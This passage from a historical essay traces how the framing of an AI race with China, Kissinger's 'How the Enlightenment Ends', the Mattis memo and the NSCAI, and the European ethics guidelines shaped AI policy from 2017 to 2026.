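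Lee's book came out five months before the order and could have influenced it. Executive orders have no footnotes, so the absence of his name proves little. But an American initiative was likely even without it. In May 2018, before the book was published, the White House set up the committee that would coordinate the initiative, and the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent Trump a memo urging a national AI strategy. By early 2019 more than a dozen other governments had announced AI initiatives of their own.

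Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official with no technical training, was famous for his theory of the "Thucydides trap", that war often follows when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, a 2019 essay in *The National Interest*, he argued that Americans were wrong to think their lead was secure, citing China's successes in face recognition and mobile payments and the amount of data its huge population produced. In August 2020 he and Schmidt published a paper with nearly the same title, in which they called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

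Allison's first essay appeared in December 2019, ten months after Trump signed the order and more than two years after the State Council's plan. His evidence also overlapped heavily with Lee's. He added a theory of why such contests end in war, and the authority of a former government official. The joint paper may have mattered more than the essay because Schmidt was by then chairing the National Security Commission on AI, but his role also makes it hard to separate commentary from official advice. The government documents of 2017 to 2019 mostly influenced the commentators, rather than the other way around.

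### The danger of talking about a race

Several researchers objected to the race framing almost as soon as it appeared. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that the rhetoric of a race is dangerous whether or not a race is under way. They dated their paper November 2017, the month of Schmidt's talk. Both worked at Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to run CSER, the institute that Hawking advised.

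Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished talk of a race from an actual race. They argued that deciding how to use a powerful technology safely takes long discussion among many groups, and that politicians who believe a rival is about to win begin to see that discussion as an unpatriotic delay. Talk of a race also discourages researchers in different countries from working together. It can even start a real race, because each government hears that the other is racing and spends more to keep up. In a real race, developers have a reason to neglect safety, and the side that fears losing has a reason to consider force. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

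The Sputnik comparison supports critics of the AI race more than Schmidt and Lee seem to have noticed. After 1957, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The United States turned out to be ahead, but it still went on to build hundreds more missiles. Sputnik led to the creation of NASA and better science teaching in the United States, but it also made the nuclear arms race worse.

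Nobody in the West invented China's ambitions. In its plan, the State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage", seizing the initiative in international competition and using AI in national defence. American officials would have been careless to ignore this. Elsa Kania, another of the plan's translators, took it seriously, arguing that its detailed agenda and significant funding set it apart from mere rhetoric and that China might surpass the United States. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepted the point, citing China's goals as an example of a real change in strategy.

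Other experts on China thought that Western readers had misunderstood what kind of document the plan was. Rogier Creemers, who wrote the first part of the translators' analysis, called it "not a moonshot". The moon landing had one clear objective, he said, whereas the State Council's plan was like a list for Santa Claus, with little explanation of how to get any of it except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers accepted that the government would put real resources into the plan, but he thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination, because Chinese leaders were mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare and crowded cities. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations similarly saw the plan as old-fashioned central planning, and expected its more spectacular parts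 to lapse even if the overall push succeeded.

Triolo and Webster doubted that one country could lead in "AI." A Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese speakers but be unable to sell it in other languages because it had trained the software on Chinese data. They also expected leadership to come mostly from private companies rather than ministries.

These objections weaken Schmidt's version more than Kania's. China's ambition was real, official and partly military, but the State Council had written a broad plan for modernising the country, and American speakers presented it as a timetable for defeating the United States. A government that is behind in one application can invest in it, but if it believes it is about to lose everything, it may decide to skip safety tests.

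The objection spread to security specialists. A 2018 essay in Defense One accepted that the competition was real but thought it much wider than an arms race, since AI would also affect employment and inequality. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by CNAS, the think tank that had given Schmidt his platform, attacked the idea of a race directly. It acknowledged that Putin's view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, but argued that the real danger was that countries that believed in a race might rush unsafe systems into use, not that they might fall behind. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* blamed both governments' plans and statements for a zero-sum picture that hid more than it explained.

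*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) extends the argument to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states will act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a rival that sees itself losing has strong reasons to attack first, and the winner may end up with a system it cannot control. Their argument develops the idea in Musk's reply to Putin into a theory and shows clearly how the competition and existential-risk framings conflict.

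### A race for both parties

The framing persisted despite this criticism. Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made it official policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His administration released its AI Action Plan that July.

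In the Action Plan, officials wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* also quotes their claim that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Putin had made a cruder version of this claim to the schoolchildren eight years earlier. Trump issued two more orders before the end of the year. One, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance". The other, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says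 that even a June 2026 order largely about cybersecurity was meant to keep the United States the global leader.

By 2026 members of Congress from both parties were using the race with China to argue for quite different policies. Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, cited it in support of a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, used it to support coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed that America had to lead, but accused Trump of giving away its advantage by allowing exports of some AI chips to China. He wanted to restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

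Hawking's warning gave officials no obvious remedy, but almost any policy can count as a way to beat China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told *Roll Call* that the competition was real but that politicians used it "to unlock" measures that should be judged on their own merits, including faster construction and overriding state laws. One Republican, Blake Moore, said he worried that his colleagues kept talking about beating China without having a strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) similarly thought that the Action Plan contained steps the country needed to preserve its advantage, but that few people were working on a strategy for the wider changes AI would bring.

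Voters were less enthusiastic than their representatives. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as critical. A year later, in a Quinnipiac poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The pollster Dan Cassino thought talk of a race with China might make data centres "more palatable" to Republicans. But many voters blamed data centres for rising energy prices, and he noted that during the war in Iran they had not accepted national security as a reason to pay more for energy.

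## Kissinger's essay and the American AI commission, 2018–2020

In a 2018 magazine essay on AI, Henry Kissinger worried less about the race with China than about people coming to rely on machines whose conclusions they could not understand. He also feared that governments would study the military uses of AI and miss this larger change, and he suggested that the president appoint a commission of thinkers. Before the end of May, the defence secretary had quoted him in a memo to Donald Trump, and in August a law created a commission on AI. This is the best-documented case in these years of a magazine essay reaching a government, but the dates make it a much weaker case of an essay changing what a government did.

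### A lecture on Go

Kissinger published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in the June 2018 issue of *The Atlantic*. The essay begins with a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier, where he had nearly skipped a session on AI. In late 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Kissinger recalled that Eric Schmidt, whom he hardly knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back and listen. He stayed and heard the session's speaker describe a computer program that had taught itself Go and would soon challenge the world's champions.

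Kissinger names neither the event nor the speaker in the essay. The event was probably the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of European and North American politicians, executives and academics. AI was on its published agenda in June 2015, and the participant list included Kissinger, Schmidt and the most likely speaker, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Kissinger later gave the year as 2016, according to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), an account of a talk at MIT in the student newspaper The Tech. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol before the 2016 meeting, so the date in the essay fits his story better.

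Kissinger admitted that he had no technical competence. He organised informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, which made him more worried. Schmidt helped him set up these discussions, so one of Kissinger's guides to the subject also chaired the Pentagon's advisory board on technology.

The essay mainly compares AI with the printing press, which Kissinger argued allowed empirical knowledge to spread in the fifteenth century, as an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. He thought the internet was already undoing some of this, because people looked up facts for immediate use and seldom asked what they meant, and politicians under constant pressure from small groups had no time to reflect. AI could go much further, he argued, by supplying answers that nobody had reached by reasoning. He wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas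 spread by a new technology, whereas the present had produced a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy".

Kissinger's comparison between AI and printing oversimplifies the history. Printing came more than two centuries before most of the philosophers he had in mind, and early printers profited from selling indulgences and a manual for witch-hunters. Like AI, printing long lacked a guiding philosophy. One eventually followed, but only after the wars of religion, so the precedent could be either reassuring or alarming.

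### Three concerns

Kissinger's first concern was that AI might produce results nobody intended. He thought machines were more likely to misinterpret instructions, because they lacked context, than to turn on their creators as in science fiction. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to chat like a 19-year-old girl but soon produced racist abuse. He blamed the machine's inability to define "friendly" and "reasonable", though hostile users had deliberately taught Tay to be offensive. He acknowledged that some people in the industry considered it a badly designed experiment. He also asked whether small deviations might build up into catastrophic ones, a concern close to Bostrom's problem of the badly chosen goal.

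Kissinger's second concern was that AI might change human thought and values even when it did what people wanted. People play Go partly to learn ways of thinking that might help them elsewhere in life, whereas a Go program is designed only to win. He wondered whether parents would want their children to learn values from conversations with an algorithm.

The title of the essay comes from his third concern, that AI might reach the right answer and be unable to explain it. He argued that every civilisation has had a way of explaining the world, whether through religion, reason, history or ideology. He asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed its explanatory power and societies could no longer interpret their world in terms meaningful to them. This is the core of the end-of-reason framing. It differs from the existential-risk framing because people can lose the habit of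 understanding things for themselves even when the machine is obedient, accurate and useful.

Go was a weak example because little depends on understanding a board game. By 2021, Schmidt had found a better one. Researchers at MIT had trained a neural network to search huge chemical libraries for antibiotics, and it identified a drug they named halicin. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the scientists knew the drug worked but not why. He was only partly right, because the MIT team did work out that halicin kills bacteria by upsetting the electrical gradient across their membranes. Why the network chose halicin remained unclear. Doctors had also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, without giving up on reason. Kissinger's worry is more convincing if unexplained answers become so common, and arrive so fast, that nobody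 goes back to investigate them.

Officials already knew about a more modest version of the problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and British MPs had discussed AlphaGo's strange move that year under the heading of transparency. Engineers regard output that cannot be explained as a defect, and a research agency can fund work to reduce it. Kissinger presented the problem as a turning point in the history of thought, which made it more interesting to readers but harder for agencies to fund.

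### Where AlphaGo got its goal

Kissinger's boldest technical claim was that AI, unlike ordinary automation, deals with ends rather than means, because "it establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo, the program that first caught his attention, is a good test of this claim.

DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo its objective before it had played a game. A win scored +1, a loss scored −1, and every position before the end scored zero. They first trained a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. Versions of the network then played one another, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less. A second network learned to estimate the winner from any position. During a match, the program used both networks to decide which sequences of moves to examine.

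AlphaGo could not choose a goal other than winning, such as playing beautifully or letting Lee Sedol win. It learned how to win, including intermediate aims that nobody had programmed. For instance, because a victory by half a point scored the same as a victory by fifty, it would give up territory to make a narrow win safer. Kissinger could reasonably have said that such a program chooses its own methods, or even its own subgoals. Bostrom had made the same distinction between an agent's final goal and the instrumental goals it adopts along the way. Kissinger also supported this narrower claim later in his essay, where he wrote that AI would probably win "any game assigned to it".

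Some of his other descriptions were also inaccurate. He wrote that AI systems constantly change as they take in new data, but AlphaGo's networks did not change during its match with Lee. The program he described, which learned only from the rules and games against itself, resembles DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero more than the version that beat Lee. At MIT he marvelled that self-driving cars inched forward at traffic lights although nobody had told them to. The Tech's reporter pointed out that engineers had either programmed the behaviour or trained the cars on data from drivers who did the same.

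The mistake about objectives matters for policy. Kissinger asked who would be responsible for AI's actions, and it would be hard to say who was answerable for objectives that a machine chose itself. But when a company chooses the objectives, a government can question the company about them.

Kissinger's third concern still holds after the correction, because people can wonder about AlphaGo's move without supposing that the program chose its own goal. DeepMind could report that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand, but it could not explain the move as one Go player would to another. Professionals later studied AlphaGo's games and adopted many ideas from them, so in Go, at least, human players kept reasoning and had more to reason about.

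### Yuk Hui's reply

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui (2019) argued that the Enlightenment was continuing in the form of modern technology, not ending. In his account, Europeans had used ships, maps and weapons to spread their idea of universal reason around the world, and technology itself had since become the force making it uniform. Technology had "become its own philosophy". If Hui is right, Kissinger was wrong to think that technology lacked a guiding philosophy, and the problem is instead that everyone has adopted the same one.

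Hui also complained that Kissinger told computer scientists to learn history and philosophy without specifying whose. He traced the essay's gloom to Oswald Spengler, the German writer who predicted the West's decline and was a subject of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard. Spengler thought the "white" peoples had made a terrible mistake by teaching their technology to everyone else. On this reading, Kissinger's fear for the Enlightenment looks partly like fear that the West is losing its lead. Hui wanted different cultures to develop technology in different directions, and compared this to physics, where a body that changes direction accelerates even if it does not speed up.

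An undergraduate thesis is weak evidence of what a man believed nearly seventy years later, and Hui offered officials little they could use, since he thought only philosophical thinking could answer the problem. But he raised the important question of why the end of the Enlightenment should lead a former secretary of state to demand that the United States make AI a national priority. In the essay's last paragraphs, Kissinger had written that other countries had made AI "a major national project" and that the United States had not. Kissinger wanted a national effort mainly to relate AI to humanistic traditions, but a reader who wanted one to compete with China could quote the same paragraphs.

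### The Mattis memo

In late May 2018 Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, sent Trump a four-paragraph memo and attached a copy of Kissinger's essay. Cade Metz, who saw the memo, revealed it in *The New York Times* on 26 August and reported that Mattis thought the United States was not keeping pace with the plans of China and other countries. Mattis asked for a national AI strategy and ended the memo by quoting Kissinger and proposing a presidential commission.

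MeriTalk's *Mattis Urged AI Strategy Earlier This Year, Report Says* reports that the commission was to inspire "a whole of country effort" and put the United States ahead in defence and in a wider "transformation of the human condition". The last phrase comes from Kissinger, who had complained that governments were more likely to investigate AI's uses in security and intelligence than to explore the transformation of the human condition that AI had begun. He meant that people should try to understand this transformation before it overtook them. Mattis, whose department was responsible for many of those security uses, instead presented the transformation as something America should lead.

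Kissinger had already mentioned other countries' national projects, so the theme of competition was not new with Mattis. Mattis may also have had a practical reason to use loftier language than usual and talk about more than weapons, because he needed Silicon Valley's help. Thousands of Google employees were protesting that spring against their company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and on 1 June Google announced that it would withdraw.

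By the standards set out earlier, this is strong evidence of contact, because Mattis quoted the essay when arguing for his recommendation and recommended the same kind of body as Kissinger had. It is weaker evidence that Kissinger changed Mattis's mind about AI. Mattis had already told a *Wired* reporter, soon after China published its plan in 2017, that his department needed to do more with the technology, as OODA Loop records. He could also have learned Kissinger's opinions directly, since the two men had served together on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company.

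Nobody has shown that the memo affected Trump. Metz could not tell what impact it had, and White House science officials told him that AI was already a priority for national research. The government did not publish the memo, and McWillie complained in an opinion piece for a military news site that the public knew little more than that it existed. Most of what is known about its wording comes from the passages in the *Times*.

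### What was already under way

The essay, the memo and several new government bodies all appeared within five months of 2018. In chronological order, they look like this:

| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Elise Stefanik introduces a bill in the House to create a national security commission on AI |
| 9 May | Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduce a Senate version |
| 10 May | The White House announces a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
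| By late May | Kissinger's essay is in print |
| Late May | Mattis sends his memo to Trump |
| Late June | The Pentagon announces the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| 23 July | Congressional negotiators agree to create the commission through the annual defence bill |
| 13 August | Trump signs the bill |

The commission bill matters most because it came about two months before the essay. Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging military threats, introduced it. ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats. The day after she introduced the bill, the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) reported that the commission would review advances in AI, which military competitors such as China were already embracing, and present its findings to the president. The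 separate House and Senate bills did not become law, but Congress put the commission into the defence bill. The American Institute of Physics named Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Trump signed the defence bill at Fort Drum, an army base in her district.

When Stefanik proposed a commission, people who worked on defence were already looking for a way to get the government to move faster on AI, and a commission was a familiar one. In the same month, CNAS, the think tank where Schmidt had given his talk on China, introduced a task force on AI and national security (CNAS, 2018). Robert Work, who had founded Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, co-chaired it.

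It is almost as clear that Kissinger's essay did not prompt the White House committee. *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, announced the committee at a meeting with executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The committee was made up of federal officials and was meant to coordinate research. It belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, which had published the Obama administration's review of AI. Even if Kratsios saw an early copy of the June *Atlantic*, he can hardly have arranged the committee and the meeting because of it. Mattis cannot have prompted the committee either, because he sent his memo almost three weeks after the announcement.

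The government announced only one of the three, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, after the essay and the memo. The Pentagon created it to coordinate dozens of AI projects across the armed forces, and C4ISRNET reported plans to spend $1.7 billion over five years. Officials do not usually produce a plan on that scale in a month, and the centre took over work that Maven had begun in 2017. The Center for Public Integrity found that the new centre's 2019 budget was $90 million, though it had to oversee hundreds of AI programmes costing more than $15 million. Its stated focus was "near-term execution and AI adoption", which was far from Kissinger's concerns.

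Mattis's support might still have had an influence by helping the commission survive the negotiations between the House and the Senate that summer. But he had asked for a presidential commission, and the negotiators agreed on one in which members of Congress chose most of the commissioners. If his memo had guided them, they would probably have given the president a larger part. At a later House hearing, the subcommittee's chair described the aim as a "whole-of-government effort". Mattis had used similar language, but the phrase is common in Washington, so it is weak evidence of his influence. Congress would almost certainly have created the commission even if Kissinger had never written about AI.

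### The commission Congress created

Kissinger had imagined "eminent thinkers" helping to develop a national vision. Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to consider the "methods and means" of advancing AI for national security and defence, and to examine American competitiveness, research spending, the workforce, trends in other countries, ethics and the risks of military use. Papers obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2020) under freedom of information law show that the mandate also covered the evolution of AI and ways of managing it, which might have allowed the commission to consider Kissinger's question. But the clause applied only to technology "related to national security and defense".

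The president had little control over the commission. Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed it but objected that members of Congress would appoint 12 of its 15 members even though the law placed it in the executive branch. He considered this unconstitutional, so he announced that his administration would treat the commission as an independent body.

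Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, telephoned Schmidt, according to AI Today (2025), a promotional supplement for an organisation Schmidt later founded. Schmidt became the commission's chairman and Work its vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, the co-chief executive of the software company Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who had both reassured Ted Cruz about Skynet in 2016. Another member, Jason Matheny, had directed the intelligence agencies' research programme and earlier worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The members were eminent, and several were distinguished scientists, but none was a philosopher or a historian. The list of outside advisers included the philosopher David Danks, as well as Jeffrey Ding and Elsa Kania, who had disagreed about how seriously to take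 China's ambitions.

Several commissioners also worked for companies that sold computing services to the government or wanted to. Congress needed people who understood the technology, and in 2018 a large share of those people worked for such companies. The commissioners' jobs help to explain why the commission concentrated on how quickly the government could adopt AI.

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), published that November, is the best evidence of how the commissioners understood the problem. They wrote that the United States was in a strategic competition and that AI would be at the centre of it. They proposed five lines of effort:

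- invest in AI research and development;
- apply AI to national security missions;
- train and recruit people with the necessary skills;
- protect and build on American technological advantages;
- organise cooperation with other countries.

Most of this resembles the programme that Schmidt, who now chaired the commission, had proposed to the CNAS conference two years earlier. The commissioners shared his support for skilled immigration. They also wanted any restrictions on foreigners to be narrow, so that American universities would still attract the best researchers.

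The commissioners also set out seven principles. The first called global leadership in AI a national security priority, and the second called adopting AI for defence "an urgent imperative". They described ethics and strategic necessity as compatible, and put American values and the rule of law at the core of any government use of AI. They warned that rivals might rush unsafe systems into service, that AI could make a nuclear first strike more tempting, and that several AI systems reacting to one another might produce an unplanned catastrophe. They came closest to the national vision Kissinger had asked for in two paragraphs describing the future they wanted, in which AI would help people live longer and more freely, and the one they feared, in which it would serve repression and destroy trust.

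The commissioners, however, took nearly the opposite position to Kissinger's on the value of discussion. He complained that technology had advanced faster than people's thinking about it. They were concerned that "debate will paralyze AI development", and argued that inaction raised as many ethical problems as using the technology did. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted that people who believed in a race would start to see long discussion as a dangerous delay. The commissioners' case for proceeding was reasonable, since a delay in fielding a safer targeting system can cost lives.

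The commissioners set aside artificial general intelligence for the near term and concentrated on narrow systems. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on how far machines fell short of human common sense, although the book is about machines that surpass people. For the comparison with China, they referred readers to Kai-Fu Lee. They did not cite Kissinger in their account of the threats and choices facing the country, and neither their principles nor their lines of effort addressed his question about what happens to human understanding.

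Kissinger did speak at the commission's first public conference, held in Washington on 5 November 2019, the day after the commission released the report. Nadia Schadlow, who had led the drafting of Trump's *National Security Strategy* and was now advising the commission, interviewed him on stage. In his speech, Perry mentioned the conference's theme, "strength through innovation", and thanked Stefanik (Perry, 2019, *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, proposed spending $100 billion on AI and other emerging technologies, according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*.

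Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter* quotes Kissinger's answer to a question about military AI. He said he did not look at it as a technical person, and that he had become convinced AI would bring "a change in human consciousness, like the Enlightenment". He had made the same argument in his essay seventeen months earlier, and he repeated it here to an audience that had gathered to discuss another subject.

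### The partnership with Schmidt

Kissinger had other chances to make his case. In December 2018 he joined the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Qualcomm and Oracle at a White House meeting and referred them to his essay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger warns tech, political leaders at White House about unregulated AI*. In February 2019 he spoke at the opening celebrations for MIT's new college of computing, while protesters outside held a banner calling him a war criminal.

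At MIT, Kissinger drew on his own experience to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control had been a "theory of numbers", in which each side counted the other's missiles and agreed to have fewer. Governments cannot count AI systems this way, and they have a strong motive to conceal them because a rival's ignorance is an advantage. Officials could use this point more easily than his argument about the Enlightenment because it identified a specific obstacle to a familiar kind of treaty.

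In August 2019 Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who had just become dean of the MIT college, published a joint essay in *The Atlantic* called "The Metamorphosis". They said they were not equally optimistic about AI, but agreed that it was changing human knowledge and perception. They discussed nuclear strategy and children who might grow up with a digital assistant as tutor and friend. The essay repeated Kissinger's earlier doubts about machine reasoning, but included much more computer science and fewer claims that AI chose its own objectives.

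Schmidt was chairing the commission, and so officially advising the government, while he wrote with Kissinger, whose essay had called for a commission. He had also sent Kissinger back into the lecture that led to the essay. Schmidt did not necessarily plan any of this, and Stefanik's bill owed nothing to the essay, but these ties made Kissinger less independent than he seemed to readers of *The Atlantic*. Kissinger had learned much of what he knew about AI from the people whose work he wanted to question.

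The commissioners delivered their 756-page final report in March 2021. Schmidt said later that year that the annual defence bill contained roughly half of their recommendations. He, Kissinger and Huttenlocher published a book, *The Age of AI*, a few months after the report. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* called the book a strange mixture of Schmidt's enthusiasm for technology and Kissinger's "central European gloom", and criticised both men for accepting the industry's claims too readily.

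Kissinger himself gave the clearest verdict on the commission, perhaps unintentionally. At the Council on Foreign Relations event to discuss the book, three and a half years after his essay, the presenter asked him what should be done. He repeated the essay's recommendation to assemble a national group of leading figures to consider the questions AI raised. He recalled that professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech had worked out the ideas behind nuclear arms control in seminars, and said "There's nothing like that now". Schmidt, who was taking part in the same discussion, went on to recommend his commission's report as holiday reading.

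The partnership did produce an institution, but one closer to Schmidt's interests. Schmidt wanted to keep the commission's staff together when it closed, and Kissinger suggested reviving a project he had led in the 1950s for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which brought together experts from business, universities and the armed forces to write reports on foreign policy, defence, education and the economy. Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project on that model in 2021. AI Today describes its purpose as studying AI and "the threat from China", and says Kissinger suggested that focus. The supplement is publicity for the project, which had reason to emphasise its link to Kissinger, but the account is plausible. Kissinger had spent his life on the balance of power, so officials who used his essay to support competition with China were not entirely misreading him.

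He kept warning about that contest while also encouraging Americans to prepare for it. In October 2023 he and Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China should begin talks on limiting the dangers of AI. He died the next month, aged 100. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), Schmidt presented it at Harvard in a conversation with Allison. Schmidt and Allison returned there in December 2025 for a discussion called "Kissinger and the Future of AI".

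## Philosophers, Macron and Europe's ethics guidelines, 2018–2020

Kissinger had wanted eminent thinkers to guide AI policy, but Congress put no philosopher on its AI commission. The European Commission appointed several to the group that wrote its ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019. One of them, Luciano Floridi of Oxford, led a paper that supplied most of the group's principles and the unusual word "explicability". Another, Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, helped write the guidelines and then accused companies and politicians of using ethics to delay regulation. By then European leaders were presenting AI as a matter of values, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had made that case internationally.

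### Macron and the Villani report

Macron gave an interview to *Wired* at the end of March 2018, in the week he launched a French AI strategy. In the passage that Memex's *Macron on AI* quotes, he expected AI to "question our democracy and our collective preferences". He gave the example of healthcare, where doctors with large amounts of data could predict illness and tailor treatment to each patient. But the same data could open a "Pandora's Box" of uses that did nothing for the common good. This risk applied to his own policy, since he had announced that afternoon that France would open up its data.

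Macron thought the public would demand safeguards. In Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018), he imagined citizens wanting to be sure that nobody was using their personal data against them, and to understand any algorithm that played a role in their lives. According to BloombergQuint's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (2018), he promised "collective pressure" for transparency and expected start-ups to attract customers by showing how biased or unbiased their algorithms were.

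Macron also placed Europe between two rivals. He told *Wired* that private companies held the data in the United States, while a government with different values held it in China. He thought Europeans could defend their own preferences on privacy and individual freedom only if they helped build the technology. His ethical argument was therefore also a case for industrial policy, because it implied that Europe first needed strong AI companies of its own.

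France's AI strategy was largely industrial. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* lists €1.5 billion of public money over five years and €500 million of private funding, with the computer science institute INRIA coordinating the work. ICT&health's *Emmanuel Macron's AI Strategy* (2018) gives the first objective as building champions in the field. France was not unusual in this. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of French, German, American and Chinese policy documents, in which all four governments presented AI as an inevitable, disruptive force that called for leadership.

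Macron drew on proposals by Cédric Villani, who had won the Fields Medal in 2010 for work on the mathematics of gases and become an MP for Macron's party in 2017. Villani was not an AI researcher, so he is a good example of Galanos's expanding expert. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, commissioned a report from him in September 2017. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, published the day before Macron's speech, Villani covered data and research first, and ethics only after chapters on work and the environment. He wanted the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, pay young researchers much better and set up a network of AI institutes. On ethics, he proposed ways of auditing opaque systems, ethical training for engineers and a national committee.

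France created the institutes in 2019 and a pilot committee on digital ethics that December. By the standards set out earlier, this is strong evidence of influence, because the government spent money and founded bodies along the lines of Villani's report. But the government had asked for the report, and its predecessor had launched its own AI plan in early 2017, so France would have had a strategy without Villani, though he probably affected its details.

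Macron later talked more about speed. When he opened an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he promised to follow the example of Notre-Dame's rapid rebuilding because Europe risked falling behind the United States and China (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*).

### Fifty-two experts

EU leaders asked the Commission for a European approach to AI in October 2017, and the Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018, three weeks before Macron spoke to *Wired*, so his interview did not prompt the European guidelines. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met in June. The Commission asked it for ethics guidelines within nine months and policy recommendations soon afterwards. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. Nathalie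 Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knew the discussions well and had reason to defend the result.

The group had 52 members from 28 countries. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed several members, counted 26 from industry, half the group, by including lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC complained to them that the software company SAP was represented three times, by an employee, a trade association and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

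The Commission wanted companies to take part because they would apply the voluntary guidelines. This is a fair reason to include them, but it does not explain why there had to be so many. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission also refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

### Floridi's principles

Floridi had been chairing a project called AI4People since February 2018. By then so many organisations had published principles for AI that another list would have added little, so he and his colleagues combined existing ones. In *AI4People* (2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues took six documents, among them the Asilomar principles and the five principles that the House of Lords committee had proposed that April, and counted 47 principles in all. They then compared these with the four that doctors and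 ethicists commonly use in bioethics:

- beneficence, or doing good;
- non-maleficence, or doing no harm;
- autonomy, which in medicine means the patient's right to decide about treatment;
- justice, which in medicine concerns the fair distribution of resources.

The four principles from medical ethics covered most of the 47, but medical ethics had no equivalent for one demand that appeared in all six documents: that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and makes decisions, and hold somebody to account for both. Floridi and his colleagues made this a fifth principle, "explicability". They argued that the other four depend on it, since nobody can tell whether a system is doing good, or decide sensibly whether to delegate a choice to it, without knowing how it behaves.

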